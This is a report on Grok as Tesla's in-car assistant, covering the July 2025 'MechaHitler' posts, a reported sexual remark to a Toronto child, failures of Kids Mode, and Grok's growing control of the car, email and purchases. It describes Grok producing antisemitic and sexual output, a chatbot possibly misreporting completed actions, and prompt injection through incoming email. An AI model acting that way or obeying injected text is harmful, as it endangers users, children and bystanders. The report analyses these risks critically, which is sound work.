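# Grok in Tesla cars and Optimus robots

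## The July 2025 launch and the limits Tesla stated

In July 2025 Tesla began offering Grok as a voice assistant in its electric cars. Grok is a chatbot from the American company xAI, and the name also covers the language models behind it. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, founded xAI in March 2023. He also plans to use Grok in Optimus, the humanoid robot Tesla is developing. xAI merged in 2025 with X, the social network formerly called Twitter, and has belonged to Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, since February 2026.

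Tesla and xAI already did business together. According to Transport Topics' *Musk Says Grok AI Is Coming to Tesla Vehicles by Next Week*, xAI incurred $198.3 million in expenses with Tesla in 2024, nearly all of it for Tesla's large storage batteries. Neither company disclosed the financial terms of the Grok arrangement (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk’s latest blending of business interests puts his Grok AI chatbot*). Tesla sold almost 1.8 million vehicles in 2024, so xAI stood to gain many new users.

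A language model is a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. *MechaHitler*, an 80,000 Hours video about what went wrong with Grok that month, divides the training into two stages. Pre-training gives the model its general knowledge. Post-training turns it into an assistant with a particular character and teaches it to follow a system prompt, the standing instructions the developer gives the chatbot before the user says anything. Rewriting the system prompt can change the model's behavior a great deal without changing the model itself. It is also fast, and Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that it works without a full update.

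A voice assistant is software that answers spoken requests or acts on them. Cars have had simple ones for years, mostly limited to tasks like setting a destination or turning up the heat. An assistant that uses a language model lets the driver ask about anything, but nobody has written or checked its answers beforehand.

### The posts of 8 July

Grok had already embarrassed xAI twice that year. In February, according to Lawler's *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown*, it ignored sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed a change by an employee who had come from OpenAI. In May, Grok began inserting claims of "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on almost any topic. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and said it would start publishing Grok's system prompts. On 4 July, Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". *Why does Grok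 post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over that holiday weekend xAI added a line to the published instructions telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

On the morning of 8 July, a troll account with a stolen photograph and a made-up, Jewish-sounding surname posted a hateful remark about dead white children. Users tagged Grok, which can reply publicly to posts on X. Grok singled out the surname and added "every damn time", an antisemitic meme. A user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, and Grok answered Adolf Hitler. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), while other people got it to write violent rape stories. At some point a user supplied the name "MechaHitler",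 which comes from a video game, and Grok began calling itself that. xAI disabled the bot at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time.

None of this delayed the launch. Hetzner (2025) reports in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* that on 9 July Musk presented the next model, Grok 4, as "the smartest AI in the world" and repeated his plan to put Grok into Optimus. Hours later, on 10 July, he posted that Grok would reach Tesla vehicles "next week at the latest". xAI published its apology and explanation on the night of 11 to 12 July, and on 12 July, ahead of Musk's deadline, Tesla announced the software update that put Grok in its cars.

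### What xAI blamed, and what Congress asked

A Dutch web page, *Groks instructies*, reproduces xAI's statement in full. xAI said that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code "upstream" of the X bot unintentionally appended a discarded set of instructions to the ones Grok was supposed to receive. They stayed live for 16 hours. xAI then ran experiments to find which lines caused the problem, and named three. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The last told it to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging".

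The second of those lines explains much of what happened. On X, Grok reads the thread above the post that tags it. If it is instructed to match the tone of a thread full of Nazis, it will produce more Nazi content, and its reply then becomes part of the thread it reads next time. xAI gave roughly this explanation, saying the lines led Grok to reinforce users' leanings, "including any hate speech in the same X thread", rather than refuse. The company deleted the instructions, reran simulations of the threads that had triggered these replies, and said it had added new checks before release.

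xAI also said that it already tests a new model on its own, then connects it to the X bot and tests the combination, including the system prompt. These tests would not have caught this fault, because they cover a model with its intended instructions, and the bot on X ran with different ones for 16 hours.

Two facts fit poorly with xAI's explanation. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his weblog that he had looked for the "politically correct" line in the history of xAI's published system prompts and had not found it. The published prompts, which were supposed to let outsiders see what xAI was telling Grok, therefore omitted the instructions that mattered. Then, on 12 July, Musk wrote in a post that Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt,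 but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The foundation model is the language model itself, before any system prompt, and xAI's statement had called the cause "independent of the underlying language model".

Both explanations could be partly right. Bad instructions may bring out material that a model absorbed in training, and a model trained differently might have been merely rude when given the same three lines. But deleting the lines doesn't fix any part of the problem that came from training.

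On 21 July, members of the U.S. Senate (2025) and the House of Representatives, from both parties, sent Musk a letter about the posts. They treated the posts as part of a pattern, citing a comment in May in which Grok expressed skepticism that six million Jews died in the Holocaust. They asked for written answers by 11 August on what testing xAI completes before it releases an update to the public, and whether any of that testing measures the risk that the model promotes antisemitism or violence against Jews. They also asked what had happened to the extra checks xAI promised in May, whether tests before the May and July updates had shown any warning signs, and if so, why xAI released the updates.

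In the letter, the signatories also warned that deploying the model "across platforms like X and Tesla" without reasonable precautions would spread antisemitism on several platforms at once. They asked whether xAI planned any version of Grok, such as a "conspiracy" version, in which antisemitic comments would count as a feature rather than a bug. The question was fair, because Grok was by then in cars with a character called Unhinged.

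### What Tesla put in the cars

Grok arrived with software version 2025.26. All new Teslas delivered on or after 12 July had it. Older cars needed an AMD infotainment processor, which in practice meant a car from mid-2021 or later, and either Wi-Fi or Tesla's Premium Connectivity subscription at $9.99 a month. At first Tesla offered Grok only in the United States. According to Tesla's *Grok* page, it is available in the Model S, 3, X and Y and the Cybertruck, and owners need no Grok account or subscription. Drivers opened Grok from the touchscreen's app launcher or by holding down the voice button on the steering wheel, and the car paused any music while Grok was active.

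The driver could also choose a voice and a personality, "ranging from Storyteller to Unhinged". A later case in this report is about those characters and the settings meant for children. Engadget's *Great, Grok is in cars now too* called Tesla's own demonstration of Unhinged, posted on X, "excruciatingly cringe-inducing".

In the release note, reproduced in Not Tesla App's *Update 2025.26.3* (2025), Tesla states that "Grok is currently in Beta and does not issue commands to your car" and that existing voice commands remain unchanged.

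Tesla released Grok as a beta, meaning that it was unfinished and owners should expect faults. Grok could not set a destination, change the volume or temperature, or open a window. Drivers still used the older voice-command system for tasks such as warming the cabin. Grok also had no role in driving, since Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD (Supervised), is separate software.

At launch, Grok's output could not reach the car's controls, which ruled out accidents caused by Grok operating the car. If the events of 8 July had happened inside a Tesla, with the same wrong instructions and a user egging the chatbot on, the loudspeakers would have played ugly speech, but the car would have kept its route and temperature. This protection worked however Grok behaved, as long as Tesla kept Grok disconnected from the controls. Electrek's *Tesla’s 2026 Summer Update* (2026) reports that by July 2026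 Grok could adjust the climate and open the glovebox.

Barring Grok from the car's controls does not stop it from making antisemitic or sexual remarks. Everyone in the cabin hears them, including passengers who never chose to talk to a chatbot, and there may be nobody else to notice. xAI wrote in its statement that feedback from X users is a "significant help" in monitoring the bot, and on 8 July users in Poland spotted the change before xAI's staff did, using public evidence. Only a few people hear a remark made in a car, and no evidence of it remains unless one of them records it.

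Barring Grok from controlling the car also does not stop a driver from acting on a bad answer. *Tesla's Grok AI Has Landed. Here's What We Know* (George, 2025) describes an early demonstration in which Grok explained the distance between San Jose and Los Angeles. If the figure is wrong and the driver skips a charging stop because of it, the car could run short of power, just as it could if Grok had set the route. Wrong advice about a warning light or a road closure could also lead to a bad decision. The driver has a chance to question the answer before acting on it, but this is less of a safeguard when they are busy driving.

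### The timing, and whether the fault could have reached the cars

Electrek's 2025 report was headlined *Elon Musk says Grok is coming to Tesla vehicles just after it "went full Hitler"*. George called this "a surprising time" for what would probably be Grok's widest deployment so far, and wrote that it was not yet clear whether the chatbot would behave the same way for Tesla drivers.

Critics disagreed about whether Tesla was right to stop Grok from controlling the car. In Electrek's *Tesla launches new software update with Grok*, Fred Lambert called the update "essentially nothing" and no different from having Grok on a phone, when carmakers in China were already offering assistants that could control the car. Carroll, in *Tesla Picked a Weird Time to Add Grok to Its Vehicles*, read the same release note and thought a direct link to the car's systems might not be the best choice just then.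 Lambert is right that the product did little, but Carroll has the stronger argument. Grok had praised Hitler four days before the update, which made it a poor candidate for more functions.

Tesla did not publicly defend the timing in this coverage. It did not immediately respond to a reporter's request for comment on 10 July, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Grok AI to be available in Tesla vehicles next week, Musk says* (2025). Neither Tesla nor xAI answered Mathews a week after the launch.

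The incident on X could not itself have affected the cars. The stray instructions were live on 7 and 8 July, before Tesla's customers got Grok on 12 July, and xAI had removed them by the time it published its explanation. xAI also stated that "no other services" using a Grok model were affected. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible because the instructions were about replying to posts on X, and a conversation in a car has no thread of posts to reply to.

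It is not known whether the cars had the same weakness. If Musk was right about the foundation model, any product that used it would have the same problem, including cars. Tesla's release note did not identify the Grok model in the cars or include its system prompt. xAI processes the conversations, so a change on its side could presumably alter what a car's occupants hear without a Tesla software update, much as the 7 July change altered the bot on X overnight.

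The new model, Grok 4, also produced offensive output. On 15 July Willison (2025) quoted an admission from xAI that Grok 4, having no surname, searched the internet when asked for one, found the viral meme and answered "MechaHitler". The model was picking up the posts of 8 July, which had become search results, rather than following the old instructions. xAI edited the system prompt again, telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. Neither company said whether the version in the cars could search the web in the same way or had received the same edit.

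Published test results would have helped settle some of this. Leading developers usually release a safety report, or "system card", with a major model, but xAI released Grok 4 without one (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI published a report on Grok 4 in August, weeks after Grok arrived in Tesla's cars.

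## A reported sexual remark to a child in a Tesla

Tesla brought Grok to its Canadian cars in October 2025, three months after the American launch. Farah Nasser, a Toronto journalist who has worked for Global News and CBC, says that Grok asked her 12-year-old son to send it nude photos on the drive home from school in the family's Model 3. Ground News' *Toronto Mother Alleges Tesla's Grok Asked Her 12-Year-Old for Nude Photos*, a digest of the press coverage, gives the date as 17 October.

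CBC News interviewed Nasser, and much of the later coverage draws on its report. Accardi writes in *Tesla’s Dashboard Grok AI Makes An Inappropriate Request To Kids* that the boy had already asked Grok about the sugar in his sister's dessert and got a normal answer. He then switched the assistant to a voice named Gork and started a debate about the soccer players Cristiano Ronaldo and Lionel Messi. According to Nasser, after a short exchange Grok said, "Why don't you send me some nudes?"

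### What is on video

Nobody recorded that remark. Nasser wrote on TikTok that she wished she had recorded it, but she was driving. When she reached her garage, she sent the children inside and filmed herself asking Grok about the earlier conversation.

Daily Hive quotes much of the video. Grok called Nasser a weirdo, blamed its "evil twin Ronaldo", and suggested flirting with a waitress. Nasser said it had earlier asked her to send something, and asked what. Grok answered, "A nude, probably," and when she asked why, it gave a crude sexual reason. Nasser then said it had been talking to a 10-year-old. Grok denied this and said that would be illegal "unless you're role-playing as one, but don't", then joked that it might have meant "newt".

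CBC could not verify the first conversation, according to MobileSyrup's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI reportedly asked Toronto boy to send nudes* (2025). The video supports Nasser's account only in part. Grok's explanation is weak evidence that it made the remark, because language models asked why they said something will often give a reason even if they never said it. Grok's reply "A nude, probably" is better evidence, because Nasser had mentioned only "something". But "send nudes" is a common internet joke, and a chatbot playing a crude character could have guessed it. Grok also may not have had access to the earlier exchange. Wiltshire (2026), in *Tesla’s Grok is the best AI assistant I’ve ever used*, found that Grok in a car kept no memory between sessions, though he was testing a later version.

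The video is a problem for Tesla and xAI even if the first remark never happened. In the exchange that Daily Hive quotes, Grok brought up the waitress and the nude before Nasser said anything sexual. She also says the setting for adult content was off.

Reports disagree about the son's age. A headline listed by Ground News gives it as 10, the age Nasser mentions on camera. Daily Hive reports that he was 12 and that Nasser's daughter and her daughter's friend, both 10, were also in the car. Nasser may have misspoken or meant one of the girls. Whichever age is correct, all three children were too young to use Grok under xAI's rules.

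The accounts agree on the persona, which matters more. Accardi and MobileSyrup both report that the boy chose Gork, and Nasser herself told CBC it was Gork.

### The settings and the age rules

Accardi lists five personas (selectable voices and characters) in the car: Rex ("calm male"), Sal ("smooth male"), Ara ("upbeat female"), Eve ("soothing female") and Gork ("lazy male"). The first four labels describe how a voice sounds, and most people would assume the fifth does too. But Gork seems to have also changed what Grok said. "'Lazy male' doesn't describe Gork," Nasser told CBC. She said a label such as "R-rated" or "spicy" would have kept her son from pressing the button. The normal answer about the dessert fits her view that the persona made the difference, though one answer can't prove it.

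The NSFW ("not safe for work") setting allows sexual and other adult content. Nasser says it was off. Kids Mode, a separate setting meant to make Grok suitable for children, was also off. A parent could easily assume that with NSFW off, a child would hear nothing worse than a rude joke. Tesla's support page for Grok doesn't mention either setting or age.

xAI did have age rules. Under xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025), users must be at least 13 and must confirm it, and those aged 13 to 17 need permission from a parent, who must also agree to the terms. Parents who use Grok with their children must select "the appropriate features for their needs". xAI also warns that Grok may produce coarse language or "sexual situations" if users choose certain features or use suggestive language themselves.

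These rules depend on users signing up. In a Tesla, people can talk to Grok in guest mode, so they may never give an age. MobileSyrup reports that some cars in Canada installed Grok automatically. Nasser's family had owned their Tesla since 2022, and no purchase or setup would naturally have led them to think about a chatbot's settings.

Anyone in a family car can talk to Grok, whereas a phone usually has one main user. An adult's agreement to the terms therefore doesn't establish who is speaking. Grok will respond to a child in its default mode unless a parent has already found Kids Mode and switched it on. Nasser had little reason to look for it, since Grok had seemed harmless until then.

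### The replies

xAI replied to CBC's request for comment with what appeared to be an automatic message, "Legacy media lies." Daily Hive got the same reply. Tesla did not respond to CBC.

xAI was probably the only company that could have settled what happened, since it processes the conversations and Tesla states that they are anonymous to Tesla. xAI's terms allow its staff to review conversations for purposes such as improving the product. It is not clear that xAI still had this one, or could have found it if the family was using guest mode, but it gave no sign of having looked.

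In response to the case, Canada's artificial intelligence ministry said it takes such reports seriously, according to Ground News. That secondhand summary does not indicate that the ministry took any action. In separate comments about chatbots in general, carried by CJME, the minister, Evan Solomon, told The Canadian Press that people were asking whether access to parts of chatbots should depend on age. "We're going to look at that," he said.

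The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, lists the case in its database of AI incidents. OECD's *Tesla Grok AI Chatbot Solicits Nudes from 12-Year-Old in Toronto* (2025) classes the case as an incident that caused harm, rather than a hazard that might cause it. The assessment is labeled as written by an AI system and contains no new evidence about the conversation.

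### Does Kids Mode answer the complaint?

Neither company defended the product in its replies, but there is a decent case for them. The worst remark is unproven. Tesla offered a children's mode, which Nasser had not turned on, and her son was below xAI's minimum age. xAI had warned parents about sexual content and told them to choose suitable features, and the boy picked the persona himself with his mother in the car. An assistant that adults enjoy joking with will often be unsuitable for a 12-year-old, and a separate children's mode is a sensible way to serve both.

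Most of this is true, and Kids Mode might well have prevented the episode. But adults use the NSFW switch too, and those who leave it off are also choosing not to have a car that talks about nudes. If Nasser is right about the switch, Grok failed to follow the setting she had, and the availability of Kids Mode doesn't excuse that.

If turning the switch off blocks only explicit material and not crude jokes, as the companies could argue, they needed to tell owners so. Business Insider quotes Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford University, as saying that a company that doesn't "draw a hard line at anything unpleasant" ends up with more gray areas. She was discussing how xAI weeds out illegal sexual content, but the same problem arises when a persona makes sexual jokes while adult content is supposedly off.

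The label undermines the point about the boy's choice. "Lazy" suggests an assistant that can't be bothered to answer properly. Neither a child nor a parent could tell from the label that Gork might talk about sex. xAI's instruction to select appropriate features is useless if their names are misleading. Nasser could have been more careful, but the companies were much better placed to know what Gork was like.

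### The January 2026 review

There is also some doubt about how well Kids Mode works. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that studies young people and technology, rated Grok's overall risk "unacceptable" in a review published on 27 January 2026.

Testers for Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) used accounts for users aged 13 to 17 from November 2025 to 22 January 2026. They tested Grok's iPhone app, website and public X account, with both free and paid plans. They tried text, voice, images, video and "companions", animated characters that users can befriend or role-play with. They tested all of these with Kids Mode on and off, and gave some app accounts a true age and others a false one. They avoided sophisticated ways around safeguards because most teenagers wouldn't have access to them.

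The website did not ask users their age. The app asked but accepted whatever the user entered, so a teenager who gave an adult's birth date could use every feature, including companions made for erotic role-play. Grok did not become more careful when testers mentioned school or their parents.

A teenager who gave their true age got only the default chat, voice modes for stories and trivia, and one companion, a red panda named Good Rudi. In long conversations, Good Rudi began answering in the voices of the adult companions and producing explicit content. With Kids Mode on and the account's age set to 14, Grok told a demeaning joke about obese people on request and answered an ambiguous prompt with a phrase that made light of sexual assault. The image generator still produced sexualized pictures in Kids Mode. The reviewers gave examples of Kids Mode failing but did not report how often it fails.

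Robbie Torney, who directs the nonprofit's AI programs, told Klein (2026) that Grok's provocative style is "a feature, not a bug" (*‘Grok’ Chatbot Is Bad for Kids, Review Finds*). X did not respond to Klein's outlet, Education Week.

Common Sense Media didn't run any of its tests in a car. It lists the app, the website and the X account as the three ways to use Grok, and leaves out Teslas. It also had no test account for anyone under 13, so its review doesn't show what Grok would say to a 12-year-old in a Tesla.

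Its findings are still some reason to distrust Kids Mode in the car. Tesla has since offered children's story and trivia modes with the same names as the app's, which suggests that they share instructions or software. Several of the failures would not carry over, though. For example, Wiltshire notes that Grok in the car can't generate images. The car may be worse than the app at checking age, since the app at least asks users how old they are.

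### Adult modes and child settings in 2026

Tesla began offering Grok in Europe in early 2026. The Independent's *Grok AI gets a ‘sexy’ personality for UK Tesla owners* reports that British owners could choose from five modes for adults: Unhinged, Sexy, Motivation, Romantic and Argumentative. The same menu had Story Time and Trivia Game for children. Auto Express' *Talk dirty to me* says the adult modes are rated 18+.

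Wiltshire tried the modes in March. Sexy mode, the most permissive, went straight into explicit descriptions without prompting. When it moved toward something darker, also unprompted, safeguards stopped it fairly quickly. He thought the children's modes kept young passengers occupied reasonably well, but he was reviewing a car feature, not testing its safety.

An 18+ rating meets part of Nasser's complaint, because it tells parents that "Sexy" means adult content and not just a tone of voice. The Independent's list of voices does not include Gork, though Wiltshire still found a comedy voice that was "meant to sound stoned". None of these reports describes an age check before the adult modes. Tesla has not explained how it moderates these modes while someone is driving, according to the Australian site WhichCar.

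Neither company seems to have announced a change to Grok's child settings in cars after the Toronto case. Tesla did add parental controls in a software update dated 30 May 2026. Tessie's *Version 2026.20* (2026), a copy of the release notes, says they let an owner block the web browser, the video apps in Theater and the games in Arcade, but does not mention Grok among them. Later release notes, reproduced in Teslascope's *Update Rollout*, describe several new Grok functions but don't list Grok under parental controls either.

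xAI left its age clause alone in xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), effective that April. It revised the clause in October, by which time it had changed its name to SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) keep the same age limits but make parents "responsible for all use of the Service" when a minor uses it. The company now also promises safeguards for minors "as required by applicable law".

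That law may become stricter in Canada, where the government introduced a bill on 10 June 2026 with new requirements for AI chatbot services. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) welcomed the bill the next day, while announcing that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law by launching Grok's image generator without appropriate safeguards. His investigation did not cover Grok in cars.

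## From conversation to control of the car and personal accounts

Tesla kept Grok away from the car's controls for less than six months. The 2025 Holiday Update let drivers add stops to a route or change it by talking to Grok, according to *马斯克：Grok语音控制特斯拉FSD功能将在3个月左右推出* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The 2026 Spring Update added a wake phrase, "Hey Grok", so drivers could start a conversation without pressing anything. It also added location-based reminders, so a driver could ask Grok to remind them to buy orange juice when they were nearly home.

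The Summer Update of July 2026 let Grok make phone calls, find and play music, and answer questions about the car, besides adjusting the climate and opening the glovebox. Electrek described these functions as what Grok had been missing, but its reviewer thought Tesla was only catching up with other premium carmakers.

It is not entirely clear how much of the car Grok can now change. xAI's *How Tesla enables drivers to control the car with Grok Voice* (2026), published on 19 August, states that Grok can "search the Controls panel", the menu that holds the car's settings. IT之家's *特斯拉车机系统有望接入Grok Bot，打造移动AI工作站* (2026) reports that Grok can also flip the switches in that menu, but neither account lists them. Finding a setting is harmless, but changing one might not be, depending on the setting.

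On 22 September Tesla announced two more functions for North America. One is Connectors, which give Grok access to a user's accounts with other services. Bailey (2026), in *Grok in your Tesla just got connected to your inbox*, called this Grok's biggest jump in capability yet inside the cabin. Any user can set up a connector in the Grok app by tapping the plus sign, choosing a service such as Gmail or Google Calendar, and logging in. Grok can then use the service without further setup, according to IT之家's *特斯拉北美车机上线Grok Bot，开车就能语音下单买咖啡、发邮件* (2026).

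The other is Grok Bot, an agent that carries out errands with several steps. It runs continuously on its own virtual machine in the cloud, and xAI had begun testing it only in August. In the car, Tesla limited it at first to SuperGrok Heavy subscribers and said other subscribers would get it later. The News International's *Tesla adds Grok AI assistant to cars for hands-free tasks* (2026) lists uses such as ordering coffee or a DoorDash delivery, managing a calendar and preparing work documents. IT之家 adds that a shopping bot can check the user's Amazon cart and pay for the items with the saved card details. These appear to be the newest functions in the car as of early December 2026.

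A copy of Tesla's support page from 21 April 2026 still contains the launch wording, that Grok "does not issue commands to your vehicle", in two places. By then drivers had been changing their routes through Grok for months. Most owners would take the sentence to mean that Grok can't affect where the car goes, though one could argue that a new stop on the map isn't a command to the vehicle. Someone who read the page to decide whether to let a child play with the assistant would have been misled.

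### How a spoken request reaches the car

xAI gives an example of a request that Grok can handle. In a single sentence, a driver asks for a route home that includes a grocery stop and then a trip to the pool for the children's swimming.

The car sends the speech to xAI, which is presumably why Grok needs Wi-Fi or Premium Connectivity. The model there has a list of functions it may use, which developers call tools. Each has a name, a description and blanks to fill in, such as an address. The model can't move anything in the car by itself. It picks a function and fills in the blanks, and ordinary software runs the function. For this trip, it would first pick a search function, which returns addresses for a store and a pool, and then pass both addresses in the right order to a navigation function. The car adds the stops to the route, and Grok tells the driver that they have been added.

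xAI describes the search and the stops but not the software in between, so the details above are the usual design for such systems rather than a published account of Tesla's. They fit what is public about Grok, though. LiveKit, a company that sells tools for building voice agents, advertises that developers can connect Grok's voice interface to functions of their own.

At launch, Tesla's protection was that Grok had no access to car functions. The protection now depends on which functions Grok can use and which inappropriate commands the car's software blocks. This can still be quite strong. If the most drastic function available is opening the glovebox, even a badly malfunctioning Grok can do nothing worse. But Tesla has added functions with each update, and by September they included sending email and spending money.

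Grok's offensive output is weak evidence of how well it carries out commands in the car, because a model that users can goad into praising Hitler may still set the temperature correctly. xAI's handling of changes to Grok is more relevant. The posts of July 2025 followed an accidental change to the X bot's instructions, and a similar mistake with the car's assistant could now affect which functions it picks as well as what it says.

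### Grok and FSD (Supervised)

FSD (Supervised), not Grok, still steers and brakes, and the driver has to stay attentive. But Grok can set the destination in the navigation system, and FSD drives to whatever destination is set. IT之家 describes a demonstration by early users in which a driver with FSD engaged on city streets asks Grok to order their usual iced coffee from a nearby Starbucks. Grok routes the car to the store, confirms the drink and the price, and places the order. FSD then drives the car there. If Grok had picked the wrong branch, FSD would have driven to it just as safely.

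Musk wants to connect Grok more closely to FSD. He first discussed the idea in February 2026, according to Asianet Newsable, and in June he estimated that owners could talk to FSD through Grok in "about 3 months or so". They would be able to say things like "turn right here" or "drop us off here", as they would to a chauffeur. These instructions would be useful because a driver often knows which entrance they want when the car doesn't, and Electrek quotes Musk as saying that parking at the destination is "by far the biggest reason" people now intervene with FSD. For now, drivers can sometimes get FSD to take a different turn by using the turn signal.

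In July a Tesla owner posted that FSD would be at least twice as useful in residential areas if he could tell it which driveway to enter. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, replied "Working on it", as IT之家's *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能，未来可像与司机对话般指挥自动驾驶* (2026) reports.

The feature does not seem to have shipped. Musk's three months ended in September. On 22 November, Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* described the new features of FSD version 15, which Tesla had begun giving to early-access users, and did not include spoken commands. Nedelea also describes a test drive by Sawyer Merritt, who could see on the screen which parking space FSD had chosen but couldn't change it by tapping another one. He had to take over, select the space and engage FSD again. Spoken commands probably can't change the space yet either, since tapping can't.

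The feature's risk will depend on how FSD weighs spoken instructions against its own assessment of the traffic, which Tesla hasn't explained. FSD could treat "turn right here" like the turn signal, as a request to carry out when the road is clear. A misheard word or a shout from the back seat would then cause a detour. Giving spoken instructions priority over FSD's assessment of the traffic would be much riskier, but nobody at Tesla has proposed that, and it would be a strange design.

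### Wrong answers that turn into actions

Language models sometimes state false things fluently. When Grok could only talk, such a mistake had consequences only if the driver believed it and acted on it, but now Grok can act on the mistake itself. Coverage of the 2026 updates doesn't report any accidents or mistaken purchases, so for now one has to judge this risk from how the functions work.

Most of the mistakes would do little harm. A driver notices at once if the cabin gets hot or the wrong song plays. A wrong destination takes longer to notice, especially with FSD driving, but it is visible on the map and easy to correct. Errors matter most in the functions Tesla added last, purchases and email, because a purchase is harder to undo and an email sent to the wrong person can't be recalled.

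The obvious safeguard is to make Grok read the action back and wait for a yes. In the Starbucks demonstration, it confirmed the drink and the amount. IT之家 doesn't mention such a step in the Amazon example, and describes the driver as concentrating on driving throughout. Confirmation also only helps if the driver pays attention to it, and someone merging onto a highway may say yes without listening closely.

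Grok can also wrongly report that it has done something, such as moving a meeting. The driver has no calendar on screen to check, or shouldn't be looking at one, and will find out when somebody fails to turn up. Typing in the change is slower, but the person doing it will usually know whether it worked.

### Distraction

There is a good argument that Grok makes driving safer. Drivers adjust the heating, look for music and change destinations whether or not they have an assistant, and in a Tesla they do much of this on a touchscreen, with their eyes off the road. Saying "I'm cold" is better, as is dictating a trip with two stops instead of typing two addresses. A driver who would otherwise pick up a phone at a red light is also better off talking to Grok.

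That argument works well for the Summer Update but less well for Grok Bot. Few people review documents or clear out an inbox by touchscreen while driving, so speech usually adds a task they would have left until they parked, rather than replacing a more dangerous way of doing it. Keeping one's eyes on the road helps only partly, since a driver thinking hard about the wording of an email can look straight at a brake light and react late.

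People are promoting these functions as a way to work while driving, which adds to the risk of distraction. The News International writes that Grok Bot turns commuting time into productive time, "particularly alongside full self-driving features". IT之家 imagined the car as a mobile workstation in which the driver checks on projects and assigns research by voice. But FSD (Supervised) requires a driver who is ready to take over immediately, and the more absorbing the work is, the less ready they will be. Tesla is therefore inconsistent if it asks drivers to pay attention and also offers them office work.

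FSD may make up for some of a driver's lapses, but the evidence is limited. Merritt said that during his drive of about 25 minutes, the car braked for a person running across a parking lot before he had seen them. That is encouraging, but it's one anecdote. Tesla claims that version 15 is 25 times better on critical interventions, but as Nedelea points out, the company hasn't disclosed how often the previous version needed them. Even if interventions are rarer on average, a driver can't tell from that average when the next one will be needed.

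Tesla does restrict some distractions. Its karaoke feature, Caraoke, works only when the car is in Park, which Electrek attributes to "obvious safety reasons". Karaoke isn't quite the same as talking, because it puts lyrics on a screen, but Tesla could apply the same kind of rule to some of Grok Bot's errands and still let drivers order coffee. It would also be straightforward to measure the effect on drivers by comparing how quickly they brake while dictating an email, while asking for more heat, and while doing neither.

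### Text from strangers

An assistant that reads email takes in text that its user didn't write. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and doesn't always distinguish between them. Someone could therefore send the user a message containing instructions meant for the assistant. If the model follows them, it might forward private information or buy something. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it is a general weakness of language models that read outside material.

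No one has reported this happening through Grok in a Tesla. However, Grok has twice picked up text that it should have treated with suspicion: the extremist threads on X, and the search results that led Grok 4 to call itself "MechaHitler". These episodes show how easily text that Grok reads can influence what it says, although nobody planted either text in an inbox and xAI has since changed its models and instructions.

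IT之家 describes Connectors as a secure way for Grok Bot to read personal information. A secure connection keeps outsiders from logging in to the account, but it doesn't protect against a hostile message that arrives in the inbox normally. The useful defenses are to ask the user before sending or buying anything, and to limit what the assistant can do while it handles text from other people. The coverage of the September launch doesn't explain which of these xAI uses in the car.

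The damage would mostly affect accounts rather than the car, though the two could be linked. In August, IT之家 suggested that a driver might ask Grok Bot to find a meeting's location in an email exchange and send it to the car's navigation. This would be convenient, but it would also let whoever wrote the email influence where the car went. With FSD engaged, the driver would need to check the address before setting off.

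### Privacy, and whose model is answering

At the launch, Fortune (2025) raised the question of what data the two companies might share. Tesla states that xAI processes conversations under xAI's own privacy notice, and that these conversations "remain anonymous to Tesla and are not linked to you or your vehicle". If users sign in instead of using guest mode, their history carries over between devices.

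The promise of anonymity applies only to Tesla. xAI necessarily receives the conversation and can attach it to an account once the user signs in. Connectors add much more information, including calendars that show where someone will be and with whom, and inboxes that contain messages from many people who never agreed to this. Guest mode then offers little protection, because connecting a Gmail account to Grok identifies the user.

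Tesla's wording also dates from when Grok could only talk, and it appears on the same page as the outdated sentence about commands. A conversation about history can stay between the driver and xAI, but Tesla's software has to carry out a request to drive to a particular clinic. Tesla may well discard the request afterward, or keep the destination without any link to the conversation, but the April page doesn't cover this.

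Cars can have several occupants, which complicates this further. In Toronto, a child could reach Grok just by being in the car. If a passenger says "Hey Grok" and asks what is in the owner's inbox, the safe response would be to check who is asking. None of the descriptions of Connectors mentions such a check, though they don't rule one out. An owner worried about this can leave their personal accounts unconnected.

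Musk said in October 2026 that Grok Bot may use other companies' models, which also makes it harder to judge the assistant by its history. A model with a different, and perhaps better, record than Grok's might carry out a driver's errand. Grok's past failures, and any tests xAI publishes of its own models, would then be less useful to that driver. Another company might also handle the contents of the request.

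It is unclear whether any regulator has examined the assistant itself. The disputes reported alongside these updates are about FSD. Nedelea mentions federal scrutiny of Tesla crashes in the United States, and Asianet Newsable reports a lawsuit in China by owners who accuse Tesla of overstating what FSD can do. The Canadian privacy finding against X and xAI in June 2026 concerned Grok's image generator and came three months before Tesla connected Grok to email accounts.

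## Plans and demonstrations of Grok in Optimus

Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, has legs, arms and five-fingered hands. Musk has said more than once that it will use Grok. Grok could do any of three different jobs in the robot, and its record matters more for some of them than for others.

### Voice, planning and motor control

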